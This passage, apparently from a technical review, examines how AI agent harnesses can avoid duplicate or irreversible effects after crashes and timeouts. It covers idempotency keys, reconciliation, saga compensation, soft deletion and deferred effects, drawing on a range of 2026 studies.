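Many client libraries automatically repeat a failed request before any error reaches the model. When Li simulated this without keys, the share of episodes with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate action. A harness should therefore turn off automatic retries for any call without a key. AWS likewise recommends automatic reruns only for workflow steps that are safe to repeat, such as calls that accept a key.

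Li also built a more careful layer, called the guard, in under 200 lines of code. It attaches keys where a service accepts them. Before letting an identical request through, it checks whether the effect already exists, allowing for the documented delay. If it can't check, it blocks the repeat and tells the model to ask a person. It also adds a note to each ambiguous error saying the outcome is unknown.

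With the normal services, the guard raised the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 59% to 76% for mai-code-1.1-flash, the weakest of the four models tested. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% because it already checked before retrying. When requests committed late, the guard raised gpt-6-sol's duplicates from 50% to 71%. The guard had added a note that it would verify before any identical retry. The model then asked a person in 3% of these episodes, down from 12%, and relied on a check that couldn't detect a request in flight. Li recommends attaching keys silently, or stating the uncertainty without promising to resolve it.

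Li gave one version of the software perfect information by letting it read the simulator's hidden state, including requests still in flight, but it still reached only 87%. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from requests that were delivered twice to services without keys, which nothing on the agent's side can prevent.

### Retries that succeed by luck

Counting duplicates misses unsafe retries that do no harm because the first request happened to fail. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) instead scores the decision to retry. It counts a retry as justified if the service guarantees that its key will prevent a second effect, or if there is proof that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result doesn't prove this.

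Each test has a model make one decision after a request times out, in a task such as creating an issue or a software release. The test then replays that decision in three scenarios, where the first request failed, is still running, or succeeded but its result isn't visible yet. A retry without a valid key creates a duplicate in the last two.

One experiment gave the model the service's full rules and the original key. When that was the only key shown, GPT-5.6 Luna used it correctly in 40 of 40 decisions. The researchers then added one line containing a second key that wouldn't protect the request. When the line was labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key only 10 times, made an unjustified retry with the wrong key 11 times, and left the matter unresolved 19 times. When the label was "Alternative key string", Luna used the right key 39 times. Three similar phrasings of each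 label gave the same pattern, with 37 unjustified retries in 120 decisions for the "recovery key" wordings and none for the neutral ones. Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

In another experiment, the models had no key and only a weak search result, so no retry was justified. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 still retried in most cases. When the prompt described the evidence as weak, Terra retried in 38 of 48 decisions where "retry" was the first option listed and in 139 of 144 where it came later. Liu and colleagues don't count these retries as rule violations, because the prompt included no explanation that a search result could be out of date. Timeout messages in real tools seldom include one either.

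These rates may not carry over to a full agent, because the four tasks were invented, the researchers chose the wording, and the models ran with their reasoning switched off. One comparison suggests the difference can be large. In a supporting test of single decisions, gpt-5.6-sol made the cautious choice all 128 times, leaving the outcome unresolved. In Limbo, where an episode allows up to 40 tool calls, a model with the same name caused duplicates in 65% of late commits.

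Luna's mistakes do suggest having the harness take the key straight from the intent record and never show keys to the model. Otherwise, the agent's conversation may contain old keys from tool output or earlier requests, and the model can pick up the wrong one.

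## Finding out whether an interrupted action took effect

Resending a request with its original key often settles an open intent, but the key for vol-17 expired on Saturday night, and some services never accept keys. In either case, the engineer has to find out from the target service whether the action took effect, which is called reconciliation. This can take seconds, but it depends on how much information the service can provide about past actions.

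### The reconciliation procedure

A restarted harness can carry out most of these steps without a person:

1. Make sure the crashed harness has really stopped. If it is still running, it may send more calls during the checks.
2. List the open intents.
3. Look for a reply that reached storage before the crash, for example in a gateway's log.
4. If there is no stored reply, query the target service. Use the status query and permanent ID from the intent record, and allow for any delay noted there.
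5. Sort the result into happened, did not happen or unknown.
6. Close the intent, retry the action or escalate to a person.
7. Resume the task once no open intent affects the remaining steps.

| Result | Evidence it requires | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | The service shows the effect, and the harness can match it to this call | Write a completion record that includes the evidence |
| Did not happen | The service shows no effect, and the request can no longer take effect | Check authority and preconditions again, then retry |
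| Unknown | Anything weaker, including a query that fails | Keep the intent open, block repeats and escalate |

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime that sorts outcomes in much the same way.

Establishing that an action did not happen takes more evidence than establishing that it did. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a query can return the correct current state while an older request is still in flight. A missing refund therefore counts as "did not happen" only if the provider definitely rejected the request or the provider's published limits on processing and listing delays have passed.

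If a call's outcome is unknown, Zhang's runtime treats any one-time permission for the call as used. It restores the permission only with proof that the call never started. Under that rule, M. Ortega would have to approve the deletion of vol-17 again on Monday before a retry.

Escalating means giving a person enough information to decide what to do next. Zhu and colleagues recommend including the exact requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work, the permitted next actions, and the resources already used. For an interrupted refund, the message could be: "We sent a $40 refund for account 4417 at 22:15 on Friday and received no reply. It isn't on the provider's list, but they publish no time limit for refunds to appear there. The closing email is still unsent. Please ask the provider whether the request is pending. Do not issue another refund until they reply."

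### What "volume not found" shows

At 09:05 on Monday, the engineer looks up volume 6b1f-0d92, and the storage provider replies "volume not found". The engineer can't tell from this reply whether the agent deleted the volume on Friday night. Even if the agent's request was lost, a colleague may have noticed the unfinished job on Saturday and deleted the volume by hand, or a scheduled clean-up of detached volumes may have removed it on Sunday.

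Zhu and colleagues distinguish queries about the current state from queries about the history of attempts. Looking up the volume is a query about the current state. To find out who deleted it, the engineer needs the history, such as the provider's activity log, if it keeps one. An entry for Friday at 22:14 with the key close-4417-a/2 would tie the deletion to the intent record. An entry with no key, made under a password that several people and programs share, would show when the deletion happened but not who requested it.

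The volume may still exist when a lookup returns "not found". The engineer may be looking in the wrong account or region, and some services give the same reply to anyone who lacks permission to see an item. She can guard against this by looking up another volume that she knows exists in the same place.

If vol-17 really is gone, the job can continue no matter who deleted it, because there is nothing left to delete. The engineer can close the intent, but the completion record should contain only what she established: "volume absent on 5 October at 09:05, cause unknown". If she wrote "succeeded", a later investigator would take it as evidence that the agent's request had worked.

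If the volume is still there, she can have the harness recheck authority and preconditions, then resend the deletion using the volume's permanent ID. This is safe even if Friday's request is still pending, because deleting the same volume twice has the same effect as deleting it once. But if the company has since decided to keep the data, Friday's request could in principle still delete the volume, and only the provider can rule that out.

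The refund is similarly hard to match to a call. If the provider's list shows a $40 refund to this customer, someone in customer support may have issued it by hand. If the provider accepts a reference with each refund, the harness can avoid this doubt by sending the action identifier from the intent record as the reference and later searching for that identifier instead of the amount.

### Preventing duplicates does not settle the outcome

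Xu's study, an unreviewed preprint from November 2026, measures how much reconciliation helps a runtime that already has a log and idempotency keys. The full runtime checks authority and stores a record of each action before sending it with a key that the target service checks. After a crash, it queries the service. Xu compared it with three simpler versions and with versions that each lacked one group of functions.

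Xu replayed the same 96 saved replies from two language models, covering 24 invented cases, to each version, so differences in the models' choices could not affect the comparison. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a support ticket, and moving a case to a new state if its current state was the expected one. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, such as crashes before and after the effect, over 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The target service recorded effects separately from the runtime's log.

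The counts in this table were the same on both systems:

| Version | Repeated effects after a crash or replay | Outcome unclear after a crash that followed the effect | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 300 of 300 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | Not in this comparison |
| Without the action log | 0 of 300 | 0 of 100 | 200 of 300 |
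| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 | No recovery function |

The version without reconciliation kept its log and keys and never repeated an effect, but it could not establish the outcome whenever a crash came between the effect and the completion record. Each of those 100 trials ended with an open intent that the runtime could not close.

This result depends partly on how Xu designed the runtime. If the runtime receives a repeated request for an unfinished action, it reports the outcome as ambiguous instead of resending the request with the original key. Stripe usually returns its stored reply when a request is resent with the same key, so resending could have closed many of these intents. Reconciliation matters most when the key has expired, the service doesn't accept keys, or the stored reply is an error.

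Removing the action log disabled four related functions at once, including the entry before sending and the entry on completion. Recovery then failed in a third of the trials, but the experiment can't show which of the four functions recovery needed. Xu also reports that in another comparison, all 170 effects lacked a final log entry, while none did with the full runtime. That result is close to true by definition, since the version being tested had stopped writing those entries.

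The original trials didn't record whether one kind of fault, a lost or delayed reply, had occurred. After seeing the results, Xu ran a supplement to test it properly. Each simpler version repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full runtime never did. All the repeats were alerts and ticket updates. The state changes didn't repeat because, for example, a second request to move a case from "open" to "closed" fails if the case is already closed. A condition such as "delete only if detached" can prevent a repeat in the same way only if the action itself makes the condition false.

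### The cost of the full runtime

The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. On Linux the rate fell from 319 to 42, and on Windows, where the output went to an external USB drive, it fell from 21 to 3. Each action also used about 10 kilobytes more storage. Xu did not time the functions separately, so these figures can't be attributed to reconciliation alone.

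On Windows, the full runtime's median time per action was about 91 milliseconds longer than the simplest version's, which would rarely matter for an agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model. The 95th-percentile time was 1.3 seconds longer, which is more of a concern. The lower throughput would become a problem sooner for a service that runs many agents through one log.

The runtime has to save evidence of an action's result before it marks the action as complete. When Xu caused errors in storing that evidence, the runtime left the action unresolved in 75 of 100 trials, though some of these actions may have succeeded. Xu treats whether to stop or continue as a policy decision. For an irreversible action, stopping seems right, because the harness can query the service and close the intent once storage works again. For a harmless status update, stopping may not be worth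 the interruption.

Xu tested one program against a small SQLite database built for the study, which honoured keys and could report what it had done. None of the ten faults was a late commit. The 300 successful recoveries therefore show that reconciliation works when the service can give a reliable answer, but not how often real services can give one. The Windows and Linux runs used the same 24 cases and code, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Xu has not published the data or code with the preprint, though a later version with more authors has gone to an IEEE journal.

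### A journal that cannot query the service

One of the recovery methods Sah and colleagues tested in UndoBench kept a local journal of changes but couldn't query the target service to reconcile it, and had no compensating actions. After a lost confirmation, it usually retried, up to a fixed limit. It duplicated effects in 51.67% of trials, compared with 53.33% for naive retry without a journal.

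The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. An extension with two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, found almost the same pattern. Among tasks that the models could complete without a fault, the journal method recovered in 21.89% of trials and naive retry in 21.48%.

These results don't show that a journal is useless, because the software retried without knowing the outcome, and a journal can't make that safe. Sah and colleagues later added a method that queries the service before retrying and stops if no query is available. In the 12-workflow test, this method found the effect in four workflows and stopped in seven, and every eligible trial of those eleven was counted as a success. The models could not complete the twelfth workflow even without a fault.

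The perfect score is limited evidence for the method because every interrupted call in this test had taken effect, so stopping was always the right choice. If the requests had been lost on the way, the same method would have left seven workflows unfinished. In a separate test with Gemini and GLM on four workflows, the method recovered in 75% of trials, compared with 43% for naive retry.

Actions that stop partway are harder to reconcile. Sah and colleagues interrupted four composite workflows in the middle of a change. Naive retry, keys and the journal never recovered. The method that queried first recovered in about 26% of trials, all of them in a cloud deployment where the query showed that the new service already existed. The other three workflows failed for different reasons:

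- Git had left a lock file behind, which blocked the next command.
- A storage service's query didn't show a partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again.
- A database had created some of its tables, but its catalogue didn't match them.

The harness therefore has to check each part of a composite action separately, because the action may have only partly happened. It also needs a safe way to repair what it finds. Detecting the lock file, for instance, is only useful if the agent is allowed to remove it and can tell that no other program is using it.

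### Planning with several possible outcomes

If the outcome is still unknown, the harness can wait, query again, continue with unrelated work, compensate or ask a person. Zhu and colleagues built a planner to choose among these options. It starts with all the states that fit the available evidence and narrows that set after each step.

Suppose the refund has timed out and two possibilities remain. Either the request was lost, or it is in a queue and the provider will pay within ten minutes. If *B* is the current set of possible states, the set after the next step is

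*B*′ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B* and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }

For each possible state *s*, the planner works out the state *f*(*s*, *a*) that the harness's action *a* would produce and what the harness would see in that case, obs(*s*, *a*). It discards *s* if obs(*s*, *a*) doesn't match *o*, what the harness actually sees.

If the harness queries the provider after one minute and finds no refund, the request may have been lost, or the refund may be queued and not yet visible. Once the ten-minute limit and any listing delay have passed, a queued refund would be visible. If the list is still empty then, the request was lost, and the harness can safely send the refund again.

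A safety check excludes any action that would cause a new violation in even one of the remaining states. For example, after one minute it blocks a second refund without a key, even if the planner estimates only a 1% chance that a request is queued. The planner uses probabilities only to choose among actions that pass the check. It prefers the action most likely to lead to a completion that the evidence can confirm. It breaks ties by choosing the action that finishes more of the task, then the one that uses the fewest resources.

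In a scripted study with no language model, the planner safely completed 28 of 37 simulated situations, counting only completions that the available evidence confirmed. Three simpler methods did equally well, including a fixed set of rules that gives priority to queries. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees and took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 192 units and 0.14 seconds for one set of rules. An earlier version of the planner completed only 27 situations because in one it kept waiting until it missed the deadline.

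The planner made a much larger difference as an adviser to language models. Zhu and colleagues gave two locally run models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, 29 situations each, with at most eight proposals per situation. With only the evidence, the models achieved 9 confirmed completions out of 58. When they also received the planner's recommended next action, they achieved 30. The same safety check blocked unsafe proposals in both conditions. Unsafe proposals fell from 317 of 399 without the advice to 123 of 272 with it.

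The study doesn't establish that looking several steps ahead caused this improvement, because the models never received advice from the simple rules, which had tied with the planner in the scripted study. A developer could reasonably try the rules first, since they are faster and easier to test. The models also worked only on types of task used while developing the planner.

The planner also received a complete list of each simulated service's possible behaviours, including when a delayed request might take effect. A real harness would lack such a list. If a list omits the true behaviour, the safety check can approve a harmful action. Even with the complete list, some outcomes stayed unknown. In one scripted case, the effect had occurred, but the service offered no query, so no method could confirm it.

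### Recovery by a model that reads the log

The rules and the planner both need a developer to describe the available queries in advance. *LogAct* leaves this work to a language model. When its Executor restarts after a crash, it adds a special entry to the log instead of rerunning the last action, so that each action runs at most once. The Driver passes this entry to the model, which reads the history and proposes ways to examine the environment and, if necessary, to finish or undo the interrupted action. Each proposal goes through the same voting process as any other intention.

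This is useful for shell commands, which rarely come with a prepared status query. A model can read the interrupted script, see where it was writing its output, and check how far it got.

The researchers demonstrated this with a task that computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each of 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until a run was unusually slow, and stopped that run, the eighth, partway. A recovery agent then read the log and counted 1,184 finished entries in the output file, which left 816 folders. It also found that the original code was listing and sorting every file on a network drive, and replaced it with a faster method. Recovery took 31 seconds, and the new code then finished the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds.

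The task was unusually easy to recover. The output file showed which folders were finished, and computing a checksum twice does no harm. The prompt told the recovery agent to redo the last intention, avoid repeating work if possible, and fix any obvious cause of slowness. The voting rule also approved every proposal automatically, so the experiment didn't test whether voters would stop a bad recovery plan. If the script had been sending 2,000 emails, the agent would have needed reliable delivery records from the mail server, and a mistake would have reached customers.

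A model that checks before acting can still be wrong about a late commit, as Li's experiments with Limbo showed. *LogAct* acknowledges that recovery by a model can't guarantee a clean state. The design also has to handle an old Executor that is still running after its replacement starts. Either the replacement cuts off the old Executor's access to outside services, or those services have to tolerate duplicate requests.

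### Blocking repeats until there is evidence

Zhang's runtime, Agent libOS, is stricter and doesn't resend a call that may have gone out unless evidence from the provider settles the outcome. If its records prove that sending had not begun, it cancels the intent and releases the permissions and budget reserved for it. If the outcome stays unknown because no developer has registered a way to query the provider, the runtime can mark the whole task as "needs attention" for a person to handle.

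Zhang tested this by stopping the runtime at six points in the process, with a separate ledger of what the provider had received. To pass, the runtime had to send each call at most once, leave unknown work flagged for attention, and reach the same result after a second restart. It passed in all six cases. These were controlled tests of the recovery rules, so they don't show how often a real agent would have to wait for a person.

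The strict rule can leave a task blocked even when it would be easy to find out whether the action took effect. For example, if the runtime crashes while pushing code to a remote Git repository, its startup recovery examines only local data and leaves the remote result unknown. Querying the remote repository could often show whether the code had arrived.

A language model could help in such cases by suggesting where to look, as in *LogAct*, while ordinary code decides whether the evidence is strong enough to allow a retry. The harness should give the model only read access here, so that it can't change the state it is investigating. For vol-17, a model might suggest checking the provider's hourly storage charges. If the charges stopped on Friday night, that would rule out the colleague on Saturday and the clean-up on Sunday, though it wouldn't prove that the provider had acted on the agent's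 request.

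## Undoing what was done, and delaying what cannot be undone

Once the engineer has settled every open intent, she knows which steps took effect, but the job may still be impossible to finish. Suppose the payment provider rejects the $40 refund for account 4417 because the customer is disputing an earlier charge, and the company has to keep the account open until the dispute ends. The agent has already exported the data and deleted vol-17, so someone has to reverse both steps in the right order.

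### The saga guarantee

Database designers faced a similar problem with jobs that run for hours. A transaction normally locks the data it uses until it commits, so a long one delays others that need the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into steps that commit separately, each releasing its locks when it commits. They called the whole job a saga.

If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ, every step except the last has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The system guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

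- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1

Either every step runs, or the system compensates the completed steps in reverse order. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits.

For account 4417, the agent can compensate for the deletion by restoring the data from the archive, and for the export by deleting the archive copy. If the agent undoes the two actions in reverse order, the restore comes first. If it deleted the archive copy first, it would have nothing to restore from.

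A compensating transaction cancels what a step did, but it doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem use the example of a flight reservation. Suppose a flight has 100 bookings, the saga adds one, and two other customers then book, making 103. Resetting the count to 100 would lose the other customers' bookings, so the compensation has to subtract one instead, which gives 102.

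Restoring a before-image can erase newer changes because it is a copy of an old state. Restoring vol-17 doesn't carry this risk, since nobody can write to a deleted volume. But if the agent had changed the customer's address, the harness should restore the old address only if the record still contains the one the agent wrote. Otherwise, the restore would erase a correction someone has made since.

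Undoing actions is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. Garcia-Molina and Salem cover parallel branches within one saga. Each branch runs its compensations in reverse order and finishes them before the saga undoes anything from before the split. This ordering doesn't help if an unrelated agent has already copied a figure from the archive into a report.

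### Saving the way back before taking the step

A database can undo an ordinary transaction from its log alone. Undoing a saga step also requires its compensating program. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore suggest storing that program in the database no later than when the step is ready to commit, so that both become permanent together.

A harness can't commit a log entry and a deletion on another company's machines together, so it has to store the compensating action in the intent record before it sends the call. If it waited for the reply, a crash could leave a deleted volume and no pointer to the archive. It also has to save the before-image first, because after the deletion there is nothing left to copy.

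Some details of a compensation don't exist yet when the intent record is written. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recovery layer for agents, gives the example of a flight booking. The tool that cancels a flight needs the confirmation reference, which the airline supplies only in its reply to the booking. The intent record can therefore name the cancelling tool and specify which part of the reply that tool will need, and the completion record supplies the value. If the reply is lost, the harness has to get the reference from the airline before it can cancel the booking.

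### Why an open intent has to be settled first

After a crash, a database that supports sagas commits or aborts every pending transaction before the saga software works out which steps to compensate. The software therefore never has to compensate a step whose outcome is unknown. A harness can't make a payment provider settle its pending work, so it has to reconcile its open intents before it undoes anything.

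Suppose the provider lets clients cancel refunds, and the harness skips reconciliation:

- **22:15.** The harness sends the refund and gets no reply. The request is waiting in a queue.
- **22:16.** The harness abandons the job and asks the provider to cancel the refund. The provider finds no refund and replies that there is nothing to cancel.
- **22:17.** The harness records the refund as undone.
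- **22:25.** The queued request goes through, and the customer receives $40.

This late commit has landed after its own compensation, and the log wrongly shows the refund as cancelled.

A late deletion would be worse. Suppose the deletion of vol-17 times out and a check shows that the volume still exists. The harness treats the deletion as failed and rolls back the export by deleting the archive copy. Ten minutes later the queued deletion goes through, and both copies of the data are gone.

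Zhu and colleagues' planner prevents this by not compensating a step while a later step that depends on it has taken effect or may still do so. The deletion depends on the export, so the archive has to stay until the deletion can no longer happen. They also distinguish a reply that confirms a request is finished from one that only confirms receipt. If the provider answers a cancellation with "accepted", the harness still has no confirmation that the cancellation worked.

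Running one call at a time, as *LogAct* does, leaves at most one call to settle before a rollback. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a formal model of a saga runtime that also runs one call at a time and, if the task fails, compensates the completed calls in reverse order.

### A better order for closing the account

An agent should take steps that someone else can refuse before steps that are hard to undo. In the original plan, the agent deletes vol-17 before it pays the refund. If the provider then permanently refuses the refund, the agent has already taken the step that is hardest to reverse.

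The plan also lacks a comparison of the archive with the volume, which is why the intent record classed the deletion as irreversible. If the harness compares them first and they match, the company can rebuild the data for as long as it keeps the archive. With both changes, the job looks like this:

| Step | Compensation | What remains after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export data to the archive | Delete the archive copy | Any backups that include the archive |
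| 2. Compare the archive with vol-17 | None needed | Nothing |
| 3. Refund $40 | Charge $40 | Both entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps fees |
| 4. Delete vol-17 | Restore the archive to a new volume | A different volume ID, and settings that someone has to enter again |
| 5. Send the closing email | Send a correction | A customer who has read both messages |

If the provider now refuses the refund, the agent only has to delete the archive copy.

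The email tells the customer that the data is gone, so it has to follow the deletion. It also comes last because it can't be taken back, and the last step is the only one in a saga that needs no compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem do suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, but they acknowledge that some actions, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation.

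If the email fails, the harness can continue forwards instead of undoing the whole job, which would be strange when the account is otherwise closed. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this forward recovery, and it works if each remaining step will succeed after enough retries. An email to a dead address never will, so the company needs an alternative, such as a posted letter.

### When a compensation fails partway

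A compensating action is another call to an outside service, so it can time out or be interrupted by a crash, just like the original. Suppose the harness is reversing a $40 refund to account 4417 and crashes after sending the $40 charge. Without a record of that charge, the restarted harness treats the refund as not yet reversed and charges the customer another $40.

The charge therefore needs its own intent record, with its own idempotency key and a pointer to the refund it reverses. The harness should also log its decision to abandon the job before it compensates anything. Otherwise, when it restarts after a crash, it may find a half-finished job and continue forwards through steps it has just undone. Garcia-Molina and Salem's system logs the command to abort the saga, then the start and commit of each compensation, so the log shows which compensations remain after a second crash. They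 also forbid aborting from inside a compensation, so the system never starts undoing one.

Retrying doesn't help if the compensation has a bug or the customer's card has expired, and the harness can then neither finish the job nor reverse it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest that a developer supply an alternative compensation in advance, such as sending an invoice if the card charge fails, or that a person repair the problem by hand. They admit that manual repair isn't elegant, but the saga holds no locks, so it doesn't delay anyone else while it waits.

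A failed compensation also raises the question of who may authorise another attempt. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes that a policy permitting an action should implicitly permit its compensation if the condition behind that permission later stops being true. Zhang instead holds that any compensation in Agent libOS would need separate authorisation.

Implicit permission is convenient and does little harm when the agent deletes an archive copy it made itself. It is much harder to defend for the refund, because a person who approves paying a customer $40 has not obviously agreed to charge that customer's card $40 a day later. But if every compensation needs fresh approval, a job that fails at night may stay half-finished until morning. A reasonable compromise is to ask for both permissions at once. M. Ortega could approve the refund together with a charge of at most $40, valid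 for 24 hours and only if the job fails.

### Who writes the compensation?

Little research on agents deals with undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds more research on building up and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

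In an ordinary saga, a developer writes each compensation along with its step. Garcia-Molina and Salem thought this was often no harder than writing the step, because many applications already include the opposite operation, such as cancelling a reservation. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write the whole rollback beforehand. A developer can still pair each tool with one that reverses it, or a model can look for the reversing tool when it needs one.

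SagaLLM, a framework that Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, relies on a model to write the compensations. As Perera and colleagues describe it, the model plans the whole task and a person checks the plan. The model then turns the plan into code that includes a compensation for each operation, and works out which inputs each compensation needs.

RAC, the recovery layer by Perera and colleagues, allows both approaches. A developer can name the reversing tool in the agent's settings or in the tool's Model Context Protocol definition, where RAC adds a field called `x-compensation-tool`. If the developer names none, RAC asks a model. Before each call, RAC writes an intent record, marked "pending", to a persistent log. When a call fails, ordinary software retries it if the error seems temporary, then tries an alternative tool that a model suggests, and finally compensates everything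 in the log in reverse order.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with agents built in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. They ran each problem three times with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the problems included failures that the instructions didn't mention:

| Problem | LangGraph | LangGraph with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily during a scheduling task | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
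| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

SagaLLM had difficulty replanning. When Perera and colleagues removed its limits and ran it on the permanent-failure problem, it went through 10 rounds of planning, used 5 million tokens, and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped without succeeding. If each compensation had been a real charge or cancellation, the recovery would have done more damage than the fault.

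The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Three runs are very few, and the paper's tables give inconsistent figures for how often RAC succeeded on another problem. Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's published code to get it to run, so the results may not represent the original system. With GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini, the plain LangGraph agent solved the permanent-failure problem every time without any recovery layer, and no system, including RAC, solved the flight problem in any run.

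An agent can also have a high success rate while doing little of the work itself. On a set of telecom support tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but handing a task to a person counted as a success if the agent left no side effects. SagaLLM completed 2% of the tasks itself, while RAC completed 99%.

The faults in these tests were tool failures. None of them stopped the agent's own process, so the tests don't show whether RAC could restart from its log and finish a rollback. The published pseudocode also has two gaps that matter for irreversible actions.

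The smaller one concerns retries. RAC retries a failed call if the error seems temporary, as a timeout usually does. The pseudocode doesn't check whether the first call took effect, so RAC could issue a refund twice if the call has no idempotency key.

The larger gap is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Suppose account 4417 reaches its last step and the email fails for good. RAC then rolls back everything it can. If nobody has paired the deletion tool with a restore, RAC leaves the deletion in place but still charges the customer $40 and deletes the archive copy, which by then is the only copy of the data.

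Perera and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that many harmless tools have no opposite. If RAC raised an error whenever it couldn't find a way to "unprint" a line of text, it would interrupt ordinary work. That is a fair objection to raising an error on every such call, but a harness can let the call run and still block automatic rollback past it. When a rollback reaches a completed step that has no known compensation and isn't on the list of harmless reads, the harness should stop and ask a person.

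A model is useful for finding candidate pairs, since going through hundreds of tools by hand is tedious. It is safer to use the model before the agent goes into service, because a developer can then test each suggested pair, for example by making and cancelling a booking in the airline's test system, and add it to the harness's table of tools.

### Soft deletion

Another way to deal with an irreversible action is to replace it with one that is reversible for a while. In a soft deletion, the service marks the data as deleted and hides it from normal use, but keeps it for a set retention period. The permanent erasure, often called a purge, happens only when that period ends. ARIES similarly delays erasing a file until the transaction is certain to commit, though the delay is much shorter.

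Suppose the storage provider keeps deleted volumes for 30 days. The agent's deletion on Friday, 2 October hides vol-17, and the provider purges it on 1 November. Until then, the compensation is to restore the same volume, with its original ID and any files the export missed. The retention period also helps with reconciliation, because the engineer can find the volume in the provider's list of deleted items, probably with the time of deletion.

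The retention period has to be longer than the company takes to notice a mistake. With a 24-hour period, vol-17 would have been gone by Saturday night, before anyone looked at the log on Monday.

Soft deletion protects the data only if the agent can't skip it. Many services also offer an immediate purge, so the agent's credentials should allow the soft deletion but not the purge. A different program then carries out the purge as a separate irreversible action with its own intent record. Before purging, that program should check again that the deletion is still wanted, because the legal department may since have ordered the company to keep the data.

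The company pays for 30 more days of storage, and the customer's data still exists during that time. The closing email therefore has to say that the company will erase the data by 1 November, not that it already has. If a contract requires erasure within a week, the retention period has to be shorter than that. If the provider doesn't offer soft deletion, the harness can do much the same by taking a full snapshot of the volume before deleting it, then deleting the snapshot later.

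### Holding an effect until the task commits

Unlike a soft deletion, sending an email can't be undone, but the harness can delay it. The model calls the email tool as usual, and the harness stores the message and sends it only after the rest of the task has succeeded. If the task fails, the harness discards the message and nobody has to send a correction.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built on this principle. The runtime sits between the agent and its tools and groups the effects of several calls into one transaction. It holds effects that can wait, such as changes to local files, until the transaction commits. Other effects have to happen at once because the agent needs the result. For example, a travel agent may have to reserve a seat to learn whether one is available. Atomix lets such calls through and compensates for them if the transaction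 fails. The developer who connects a tool to Atomix writes its compensation and decides whether its effects are held or let through. If a compensation fails, Atomix retries it up to three times and then logs the failure for a person.

An agent may need to undo actions even when nothing has failed. For example, it may try three travel plans in parallel and keep the best, which leaves two sets of bookings to cancel. Atomix therefore also controls when a transaction may commit. It numbers each transaction and waits to commit it until all lower-numbered work on the same resource has finished. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's changes, but an agent that hangs can block the agents behind it until something ends its turn.

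Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 tasks from each of three benchmarks, and made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. They compared it with a version that restores a snapshot of the whole environment and retries, a version that compensates but never retries, and an agent with no protection. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded:

| Version | Web tasks | Desktop tasks | Customer service |
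|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Snapshot rollback with retry | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
| Compensation without retry | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| No protection | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Atomix succeeded in 37 to 57% of tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues summarise the two versions at the bottom as 0 to 7%, although two of their figures are nearly 8%. The gap is large, but retries explain most of it. In a task with 10 calls, the chance that none of them fails is

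0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

With up to three retries, a call fails for good only if four attempts fail in a row, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. The chance of getting through all 10 calls is then

(1 − 0.0081)¹⁰ ≈ 92%

In a simulated 10-step test, Atomix succeeded in 90% of tasks, while a version with retries and compensation but without the rule for ordering commits succeeded in 93%. The comparison shows that an agent needs to retry failed calls, but it provides much less evidence about whether the compensations work. Snapshot rollback does about as well on two of the three benchmarks, but it requires copying the environment, which a company can't do with its payment provider.

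The email test is better evidence for holding effects. Each of 600 runs mixed file changes with two emails, for 1,200 emails, again with injected faults. Atomix released none of them before commit. The unprotected agent sent all 1,200 immediately. Snapshot rollback led to 1,351 emails, because restoring the agent to an earlier state and retrying made it send some again.

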